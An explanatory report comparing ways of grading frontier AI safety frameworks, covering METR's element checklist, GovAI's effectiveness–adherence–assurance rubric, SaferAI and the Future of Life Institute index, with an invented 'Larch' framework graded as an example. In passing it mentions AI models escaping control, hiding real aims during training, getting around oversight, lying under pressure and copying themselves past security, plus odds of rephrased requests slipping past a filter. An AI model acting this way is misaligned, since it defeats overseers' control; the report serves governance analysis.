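# Ways of breaking down the quality of frontier AI safety frameworks, compared

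## Safety frameworks and why people grade them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will keep catastrophic risks from those models at an acceptable level. These risks include help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Since 2024, several groups outside the companies have tried to judge how good these documents are. Each group breaks quality into its own set of criteria, so the same company can rank higher or lower depending on which group's criteria are used.

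### What a framework contains

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), identify four components of a typical framework in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. For risk identification, a company describes how its models could cause a disaster. For risk assessment, it explains how it will test for the abilities that would make such a disaster possible. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards it will add at each level of ability, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks that staff follow the framework. The same four components appear in general risk-management standards such as ISO 31000, which companies in many industries use.

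One provision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the components connect. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the wording for the first in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

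The threat is that someone with little training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI labels the capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers a response, "High". A model reaches it if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the help with what the same person could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI commits to withholding deployment until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to having security controls in place during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that could complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected tools without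 human intervention. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Someone must judge what counts as sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which recommends that OpenAI remove this power.

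OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra had become the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which obliges the company to apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. The company made this judgement about its own model under its own framework. Two weeks before the announcement, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had begun to revise that framework as Astra neared the threshold.

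A capability threshold describes a model's abilities, whereas risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit SaferAI, uses both to define risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. In an invented example, a developer might accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 10,000 people. Multiplying the two numbers gives one expected death a year, the same as an industrial process that reliably kills one worker annually. Few people would regard these risks as equivalent, so severity has to be stated separately from probability. Alaga and colleagues draw the line for "catastrophic" at 10,000 deaths or 100 billion dollars of economic cost, and concede that it is somewhat arbitrary.

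OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on whether a model would give a novice meaningful help. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how many novices would attempt an attack, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Developers use abilities as a stand-in for risk because abilities can be tested, and whether the stand-in is good enough is one of the main things graders disagree about.

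### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI published a beta version of its own in December 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, in July 2024.

Governments pushed AI companies to publish safety frameworks. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary promises. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France the following February. The promises fall under three outcomes: companies manage risk effectively, which includes setting thresholds beyond which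 a risk would be intolerable; they are accountable for doing so; and they are suitably open with outsiders. Signatories may change their approach as the science develops, but they must explain the change in public.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. METR counts four of them, bringing the total to twenty. By its count of December 2025, twelve had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on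 its devices.

The gaps remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework. It made the same request of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Any scheme based only on frameworks therefore can't grade several companies that build strong models.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of the twelve documents concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority also cover risks such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. They differ in how they define risk tiers, how often the company will test, and how much margin it leaves between a test result and the threshold. As a last resort, some companies would only pause development, while others would go as far as deleting the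 model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Safety frameworks also change quickly, and a grade applies to only one version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them since February 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025, and warn that version 3 came out after they had finished.

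### Who uses the grades

Companies are the first audience for these grades. A detailed assessment shows a developer where its framework is thin, and a rival's stronger clause is evidence that such a clause is practical. Alaga and colleagues hope poor marks will start a "race to the top", in which firms that want to look responsible improve their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where their reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. They also note that a company can raise its mark by writing a stronger promise and then not keeping it.

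Regulators have a more concrete need to grade frameworks, because the European Union and California have written them into their rules. A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Alaga and colleagues distinguish two styles of regulation. When the law prescribes particular measures, officials need to check that the framework includes them, but when it only requires that risk stay acceptable, they must judge whether the framework would achieve that, which is much harder.

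Investors can use a grade to estimate their exposure to AI-related risk, and businesses that build on someone else's model can use it to see what liability they might inherit. Campaigners look for failings that many companies share, since these strengthen the case for legislation. Most members of the public cannot evaluate a technical policy unaided, so a grade gives them some protection against what Alaga and colleagues call "safety washing", where a company claims its framework is better than it is.

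### What a grader has to settle

Anyone who designs a scheme has to make four choices, and each can move the result.

Breaking down a framework's quality starts with choosing the parts. METR drew its nine elements from what companies had already written, so they probably leave out ideas that no company has yet adopted. Stelling and colleagues started from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which exposes gaps common to the whole AI industry but holds a young field to standards that took decades to develop.

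Graders also choose what evidence to use. They may read the framework alone, add other public material such as test reports and press investigations, send the company a questionnaire, or ask for confidential access. Even grading the framework alone can require choosing between documents. OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is designed to meet the baseline requirements of laws including California's and overlaps in some areas with its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy as the more comprehensive of the two.

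The third choice is the scale. A checklist records an element as present or absent. Alaga and colleagues propose six letter grades from A to F, which they define partly by whether the company's effort is proportionate to the stakes. Stelling and colleagues use percentages and give more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider".

Weighting comes last, and designers have often given it little attention. A company that scores 80 out of 100 for governance and 20 for mitigation gets 50 overall if the two are weighted equally. If mitigation counts three times as much as governance, the same company gets 35. Alaga and colleagues assign no weights and list this as a limitation of their rubric, since the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. Stelling and colleagues set weights by their own view of each criterion's importance. The Future of Life Institute lets each member of its expert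 panel decide how much each indicator matters within a domain, then averages the panel's marks.

### Document, conduct and risk

A grade may be about the document, the company's conduct, or the resulting risk, and confusion among these accounts for a fair amount of the disagreement over frameworks. For the weapons provision, a grade of the document would cover whether the wording is clear, well reasoned and strict. A grade of conduct would cover whether the company waits for the safeguards or ships without them when a model crosses the threshold a week before a planned launch. Even if the provision is well written and the company follows it, the risk can be high, because a determined novice may still get past the filters, or the threshold may have been too lenient to catch an earlier model that was already dangerous.

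A company may also test carefully in private and publish very little. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method, which takes frameworks at face value, may underrate such a company and overrate one with detailed promises and poor follow-through. There is reason to think that practice does differ from promises. The *Second key update* (2025), the Australian government's edition of an expert supplement to the international report, gives the same count of twelve companies and cautions that implementation can be mixed.

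Each object needs its own kind of evidence. The text is enough to grade the document. Grading conduct requires seeing inside the company, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. Risk is the hardest of the three to grade because nobody can wait for catastrophes and count them, so graders have to estimate it from threat models and tests of the safeguards.

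The Future of Life Institute separates these more explicitly than most. One of its domains covers published frameworks, another covers the risk assessments that companies have carried out, and a third, on current harms, covers demonstrated outcomes. But those outcomes are mostly safety benchmarks, incidents and present-day practices, which provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe.

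When other people report a grade, the distinction between what a company has written and what it has done is easily lost. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, reported that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion, although the raters had reviewed the companies' documents. A reader could conclude that someone had inspected the companies' practices. SaferAI may be partly at fault, because its scale in the later study also uses the word "implementation" for exemplary scores, although the raters read only the frameworks.

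Four families of grading scheme are now in use or proposed. The table gives the leading example of each, the parts it divides quality into, and the evidence its graders would use.

| Family | Author | Date | Parts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element checklist | METR | August 2024; latest edition December 2025 | Nine common elements | Text of the twelve published frameworks |
| Effectiveness, adherence and assurance | Alaga and colleagues (GovAI) | September 2024 | Three categories, seven criteria, 21 indicators | Depends on the method: surveys of outside researchers, surveys combined with workshops, or audits with confidential access |
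| Risk-management maturity | Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI) | 2025 | Four dimensions, 65 weighted criteria | Text of the twelve published frameworks |
| Company-wide index | Future of Life Institute | Fourth edition, July 2026 | Six domains, 37 indicators | Public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a company survey |

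## The case for listing required elements

An element checklist is the easiest way to judge a safety framework. The grader searches the document for each item on a fixed list and records whether it is there. This is easiest because any careful reader can find where a company says when it will test its models, while judging whether those tests are hard enough takes a biologist or a security engineer, and often access to the results.

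Frameworks change often, so it helps if grading them takes little effort. A grader can reuse a list each time a company issues a new version, while a panel of experts would have to reconvene. A checklist also makes disagreements easier to settle, since a company that objects to a missing mark can point to the relevant page. METR prints the passages it relied on under each element, so readers can check its entries.

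Lists of required elements suit legislation because a company can check before publishing whether its framework complies, and an official can name any missing item. An official who instead had to judge whether a framework would keep risk acceptable would find the decision harder to defend, because there is no single passage to point to and the company's lawyers will bring experts to dispute it.

The main objection to this method is that the presence of an element is weak evidence of its quality. A missing element is more informative. If a framework has no conditions under which the company would hold back a model, no one can later accuse the company of breaking a promise to hold one back. On this view, a checklist identifies the frameworks that meet a minimum standard, and someone with more time can grade those.

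### METR's nine elements

The METR list began in August 2024 as a comparison of three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR extended it to twelve in March 2025 and published the latest edition on 9 December 2025. The counts in the table come from that edition.

| Element | Frameworks with it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
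| Model weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

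*Capability thresholds* differ in how precise they are. Magic gives an unusually specific example for hacking, a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new security holes, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. METR also counts xAI as having thresholds, though its limit for biology and chemistry is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 prohibited questions. That number measures how well the safeguard works and gives little evidence of what the model could do without it.

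*Model weight security* means protecting the weights from theft. METR notes that deployment safeguards only work while the developer keeps the weights to itself, so this element supports the next one. Google DeepMind assigns each of its thresholds a security level from a scale by RAND, a research organisation. It recommends level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it. NVIDIA gives much less detail, saying it will initially give only essential staff access to the weights and keep rigorous security protocols.

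*Deployment mitigations* stop users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. Companies train models to refuse, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and vet users. Anthropic sets seven criteria for its stronger standard. One is testing to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently extract dangerous help. Cohere lists blocklists, classifiers and human review.

*Conditions for halting deployment* commit a company to holding a model back if the safeguards are not ready. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its threshold until the company has found and applied adequate safeguards. OpenAI's entry rests on its Safety Advisory Group, which can find the safeguards insufficient, though leadership can override it. xAI's entry includes a requirement that the model's dishonesty rate on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, stay below 50%.

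*Conditions for halting development* go further, because they can stop training itself. METR wants them because a model in training is already worth stealing, and because some problems, such as a model that hides its real aims, may only be detectable at that stage. Anthropic promised in version 2.2 of its policy to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew its security, whereas NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Anthropic's entry may be out of date. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, so a reader of the newer version might not count this element as present.

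*Full capability elicitation* means testing a model at its best, so that the results don't understate what an attacker could get it to do. Testers may undo its training to refuse, give it tools, or train it further on the task. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since better methods keep appearing. Seven frameworks contain this element, fewer than contain any other.

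*Timing and frequency of evaluations* covers when a company must test. Anthropic's policy called for a fuller assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power, measured on tests in risky domains, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance grows sixfold. Magic committed to running a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models pass 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

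*Accountability* covers who oversees the policy and how outsiders can check on it. For example, Anthropic promised that about once a year it would commission a third-party review of its compliance with the main procedures, and Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist.

Commitments under *Updating the policy* range from Google DeepMind's yearly review, which includes an assessment of whether the company has followed its framework, to Naver's statement that it will keep its framework up to date as the environment changes.

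METR doesn't total the elements for each company, but its table shows that Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. The list therefore distinguishes reasonably well among the six companies with fewer than nine elements, but it can't rank the six that have them all. The elements that all twelve companies share are the easiest to satisfy with general language, while the two rarest, elicitation and halting development, would require a company to spend time or money.

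### How far two readers agree

METR has read the same twelve companies' frameworks twice, which allows a rough test of the claim that different readers will reach the same answer. Seven of the 108 entries (nine elements for each of twelve frameworks) changed between the March 2025 and December editions.

Three of the seven changes concern xAI, which replaced a draft with a finished policy between editions, and two concern NVIDIA. The other two look more like changes of mind by METR, which added Cohere under deployment mitigations and Meta under the timing of evaluations, although the December edition still quotes both companies describing their frameworks as first versions. The two editions therefore agree on 101 of 108 entries, even though several companies rewrote their frameworks.

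That is a good rate, but it somewhat overstates the method's reliability. In December METR marked 89 of the 108 entries as present, so someone who marked every entry as present without checking would have matched it more than four times out of five. Both readings also came from the same organisation, which presumably carried its interpretation of each element from one edition to the next.

Strangers would probably disagree more about borderline cases. Magic says that if its evaluations reach the trigger, it will require mitigations before making a model widely available. METR quotes that sentence under deployment mitigations and doesn't credit Magic with a condition for halting deployment, but I see no strong reason why another reader shouldn't.

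### The UK's 42 practices

The UK government published the first widely used list, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, on 27 October 2023, just before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It contains 42 practices in nine categories. Some companies already followed some of these practices, while others were still under discussion among academics and campaigners. The categories go beyond METR's nine elements, since the government also wanted companies to label AI-generated material and audit training data for content that could make a model more dangerous.

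The government meant the list as a guide for people reading company policies, and let each company decide which practices applied to it. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that the companies released their own statements on the same day, after a request from the Technology Secretary the month before.

In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues checked the statements of six leading companies against the 42 practices and found that the companies were not meeting them. The companies published their statements on the day the list came out, so some gaps may reflect what they chose to write about rather than what they did. Only Anthropic had a safety framework at the time, so the review mostly covered looser documents than the ones graders read now.

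The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used the same guidance more narrowly. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with one category, responsible capability scaling, which means defining progressively higher levels of risk and attaching stricter safeguards to each. Anthropic's policy already did this, so a plain checklist would have marked it present. The paper's first recommendation was that Anthropic and other companies should define verifiable risk thresholds. To recommend this, the reviewers had to judge the content of the thresholds, which goes beyond listing.

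Later lists use fewer headings. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, named risk identification, safety evaluations, risk mitigation and risk governance as the core components. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) groups advice from companies, governments and researchers into risk identification and assessment, mitigation, and governance. Both lists are close to the four components that Alaga and colleagues describe.

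### What California and the EU require

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after a stricter bill, SB 1047, had passed the legislature and met his veto. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

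- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- defining and assessing thresholds for catastrophic capabilities
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, including what triggers an update
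- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing the process internally
- managing risk from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

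California's list overlaps heavily with METR's nine elements, and METR prints the matching legal text beside its elements. METR gives no California passage for halting development or full elicitation, the two elements that the fewest frameworks contain. California's law lists incident response and internal use as separate items, but METR doesn't.

The European list, in the Code of Practice, is more demanding. The Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only what the European Commission calls the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Following the Code is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying duties start on 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

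Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a framework must include a high-level description of the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk, both those in place and those it plans. It must also contain:

- the points during a model's life that trigger lighter tests, with reasons
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including measurable risk tiers, with reasons
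- the safeguards needed at each tier
- estimates of when the company expects a model to pass the highest tier it has reached so far, with assumptions and uncertainties
- whether, and how, governments and other outsiders influence the decision to proceed
- who is responsible for what
- how the company will update the framework

Every signatory to the Code must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Neither METR's elements nor California's topics include an equivalent of the Code's forecasts, which are useful because they show whether a company expects to need its next set of safeguards in three months or three years. The Code also requires companies to give reasons, while California mostly requires a description. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five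 business days of confirming it, and at least every 12 months they must assess whether it is still adequate and whether they have followed it.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) matches the measures in the Code's third draft to commitments and practices that leading companies had already adopted. Listing measures also helps regulators in this case, because a measure that several companies already promise voluntarily is hard to dismiss as impractical.

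### What the lists leave open

The people who wrote these lists mostly chose not to set the level of safety. California's developers define their own thresholds, and read literally, the requirement to describe an approach to third-party testing is met even if the approach is weak. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) aims for more transparency and states that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The law does specify which harms count. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. That is a much lower bar than the 10,000 deaths or $100 billion that Alaga and colleagues use.

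The EU Code leaves it to each company to propose its own risk tiers and explain why they keep risk acceptable. It repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", which officials at the AI Office will have to interpret. To do that, they will need the expertise that a checklist was supposed to make unnecessary.

This openness has a reasonable defence. METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk, so a legislature would have had little basis for writing a number into law. Lists also go out of date. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter asked the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Two years is a long time in this field, and a rule requiring specific tests would become outdated sooner than a rule requiring the company to explain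 its tests.

METR has also drafted a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that a company might use to satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53. It marks which passages derive from which set of rules. METR warns that the template may not be fully compliant, and does not believe it is state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

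## The case for effectiveness, adherence and assurance

A framework can contain all nine of METR's elements and still fail to prevent a disaster. Under the GovAI rubric by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, graders judge three kinds of failure separately. The framework may be wrong, so that staff follow it faithfully and release a dangerous model anyway (effectiveness). The company may ignore a sound framework (adherence). Or the company may follow a sound framework, but nobody outside can tell (assurance).

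The main reason to separate effectiveness, adherence and assurance is that failures in each need different fixes. A company whose thresholds are too lenient should rewrite them. Better thresholds won't help a company that ships models early under commercial pressure. It needs to change who decides on releases and what that person stands to lose. A company that outsiders can't check needs to give them access. A single quality score would hide which of these problems a company has.

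Assurance fits less obviously with effectiveness and adherence, because a company that follows a sound framework keeps risk down whether or not anyone else knows about it. The case for grading assurance is that other people act on the information. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that proof of one company's compliance is particularly valuable to its competitors, because some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their rivals have deployed. Without such proof, a developer that can't tell whether its rivals are careful has a reason to assume they aren't.

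### Where the three questions come from

The three categories closely match the three outcomes that companies promised in Seoul. In AGORA's copy of the text, five of the eight numbered paragraphs cover the outcome on managing risk. Companies promise to assess models throughout their life, set thresholds, plan mitigations, decide in advance what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and keep improving at all of this. The outcome on accountability has one paragraph, in which companies promise to adhere to the previous five, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide enough resources.

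In the last two paragraphs of the Seoul text, companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, and to explain how outsiders help to judge the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. The text therefore already distinguished adequacy from adherence. But the signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company could keep that promise by announcing that none are. That announcement would earn a very poor grade for external scrutiny under the GovAI rubric.

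A forerunner of the rubric appeared earlier in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, by Jack Titus, a former policy fellow at this American research and advocacy group, proposes nine criteria. A good framework, on this account, should:

- cover the full range of catastrophic risks, including ones nobody has identified yet
- state how much risk the company accepts, as a likelihood and a severity
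- define capability levels and risk thresholds, with numbers where possible
- describe its testing procedures in detail
- commit in advance to mitigations at each threshold
- choose mitigations that would actually address the risks
- set up governance that makes the company carry out its commitments
- provide for regular updates
- make most test results and methods public, for all models above the lowest level of risk

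Seven of Titus's nine criteria concern what GovAI would call effectiveness, while the one on governance concerns adherence and the one on publication concerns assurance. Stelling and colleagues describe the list as a proposal that Titus didn't apply. That is a little unfair, because although he gave no scores, he compared the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI with each criterion and concluded that no existing framework met all or most of them.

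GovAI's rubric has 21 indicators, the narrower points that graders check. Seven concern effectiveness, nine adherence and five assurance. Unlike Titus, the rubric doesn't require a stated level of risk, and its graders must decide for themselves what "acceptable" means.

### Seven criteria and six grades

The table sets out the rubric, with the questions and indicators in paraphrase.

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader | Indicators |
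|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If staff followed the framework, would risk stay acceptable? | Plausible causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Would that still be true if something went wrong or conditions changed? | Safety margins; redundancy; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Is the company able to do what it has promised? | Difficulty of the commitments; the developer's competence; resources committed |
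| Adherence | Compliance | Will staff do what the framework requires? | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who carry it out have what they need? | Access; independence |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can an outsider see what the company promises, and why? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Have independent people examined it? | Expert review; safety audits |

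Graders give each criterion a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). They consider how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

Because of the effort test, a grade depends on the model as well as the framework. Two people testing for a month may be proportionate for a model that is barely more useful than a web search. The same testing would be careless for a model such as Astra, which OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A company that doesn't update its framework as its models improve should therefore expect its grades to fall.

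The three tests can also give conflicting results. Nobody has good evidence that current safeguards would hold against an AI system much more capable than today's, so a company could do everything the science allows, leaving little room for improvement, and still not have shown that its framework would work. Graders would have to decide which test matters more, and reasonable panels might disagree.

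### Grading an invented framework

Suppose a company called Larch publishes the following framework, which is complete:

> Before each release, we will ask volunteers with no scientific training to plan the production of a known pathogen, half using our model and half using only a search engine. If the group with the model scores at least twice as high, we will delay the release until our filters refuse 99% of the prohibited requests in our test set. The head of product will decide whether this condition has been met. We will review this policy once a year. We will publish a summary of our results.

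*Credibility* depends on whether the steps meant to keep the promise would prevent the harm. Larch relies on its test to spot a model that helps novices and on its filters to withhold that help. The test is doubtful because a written plan may reveal little about what someone could do in a laboratory, and Larch offers no evidence that the scores predict anything. The filters are also weaker than 99% suggests. If each reworded request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 300 versions would have about a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but the framework has no other barrier. A grader might give Larch a D for credibility.

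Real frameworks have had gaps of the same kind. In its first framework, OpenAI promised that if a model reached "critical" risk in any category, mitigations would bring the risk back to "high" at most. Titus noticed that the definition of "critical" model autonomy included the ability of a model to copy itself out past the security in place. A model over that threshold could, by definition, escape the safeguards meant to reduce its risk. He thought OpenAI should not train or keep a model that came close to the threshold.

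Expert opinion is the hardest evidence on credibility to interpret, because experts start from different assumptions. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute among the most pessimistic about AI, examined five published documents, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It concluded that the companies had not outlined an adequate strategy against catastrophic risk. A panel that agreed with MIRI would presumably give every current framework a very low grade, and people who helped to write the frameworks would give higher ones. So the choice of panel can decide the result on this indicator, regardless of a framework's content.

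*Robustness* concerns what happens when the company's assumptions fail. Larch leaves no safety margin, since it doesn't require filters for a model whose users score 1.9 times as high. Its filters are the only layer of defence, and its own staff test them. The yearly review earns some credit, though a company may release several models between reviews. Larch therefore gets an E for robustness.

A company that regularly revises its framework may be making it weaker. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zhu's rules count a change that both tightens and loosens a commitment as a weakening. A language model also did the first round of coding, and no second human independently checked its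 work. Even so, a grader who awards marks for frequent updates should check whether the updates strengthened or weakened the commitments.

Larch does best on *feasibility* because it has promised so little. Most AI companies could recruit volunteers and train a filter, so a B seems fair. If Larch raised its target to 99.99%, the attacker with 300 attempts would have only about a 3% chance of success. But Larch might be unable to build such a filter without also blocking ordinary biology students, and it would then be tempted to break the promise. Tightening a commitment can therefore raise its credibility grade and lower its feasibility grade, a trade-off that a single score would hide.

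*Compliance* gets a D. Larch has named who makes the decision, which some companies don't do, but it chose the head of product, the executive with the most to gain from a launch. The framework doesn't specify who monitors the head of product or who could overrule a bad decision. Exceptions matter for this criterion too. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Titus warned that this exception could undermine the other commitments, since Anthropic could invoke it whenever it judged another developer reckless.

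Companies fall short of voluntary promises, which is a good reason to grade adherence separately. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments from the 2023 agreements between AI companies and the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 54%. The scores are based on public disclosures, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would lose marks. The commitments were also broader than safety frameworks. Still, the scores suggest that a grader shouldn't assume a company does what it has announced.

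For *empowerment*, graders would want to know whether Larch's testers can use a version of the model without its refusals, whether they have enough time, and whether they can report bad news without going through the product team. The framework doesn't mention the testers. A grader could mark this as a failure or leave it blank as unknown, and the choice matters because most frameworks include little about testers' working conditions.

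Larch's framework gets a C for *transparency*. Its rule is clear enough for an outsider to notice some breaches, but the framework leaves out cyberattacks and theft of the weights, and it gives no reason for choosing "twice as high". According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), frontier companies have also set their thresholds in an ad hoc way, with limited justification.

Transparency also suffers when a company changes its framework without clearly announcing what has changed. Zhu compared each revision with the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or an announcement. The accounts omitted 30% of the material changes, or 64% if vague mentions count as omissions. Companies were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Counting vague mentions as omissions, they omitted 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

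*External scrutiny* is an F, since Larch hasn't invited any.

### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways of applying the rubric, which differ mainly in how much the graders can see. In a survey, outside experts read the framework and grade it independently. This is quick, can include many people, and suits credibility, robustness and transparency, which depend largely on the text. Grading adherence this way is close to guesswork, because respondents who know nothing about Larch's internal workings will tend to rely on its reputation.

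A Delphi study combines surveys with a workshop. Experts grade the framework, discuss their reasons, and grade it again. On Larch's panel, a microbiologist could explain to the others why a written plan is a poor guide to laboratory success, and several might lower their grades for credibility. Discussion corrects factual mistakes and shows which disagreements remain, but it also lets a confident or senior panellist sway the others. The panel has no more access to the company than survey respondents have, so its members may agree about adherence without having any more evidence.

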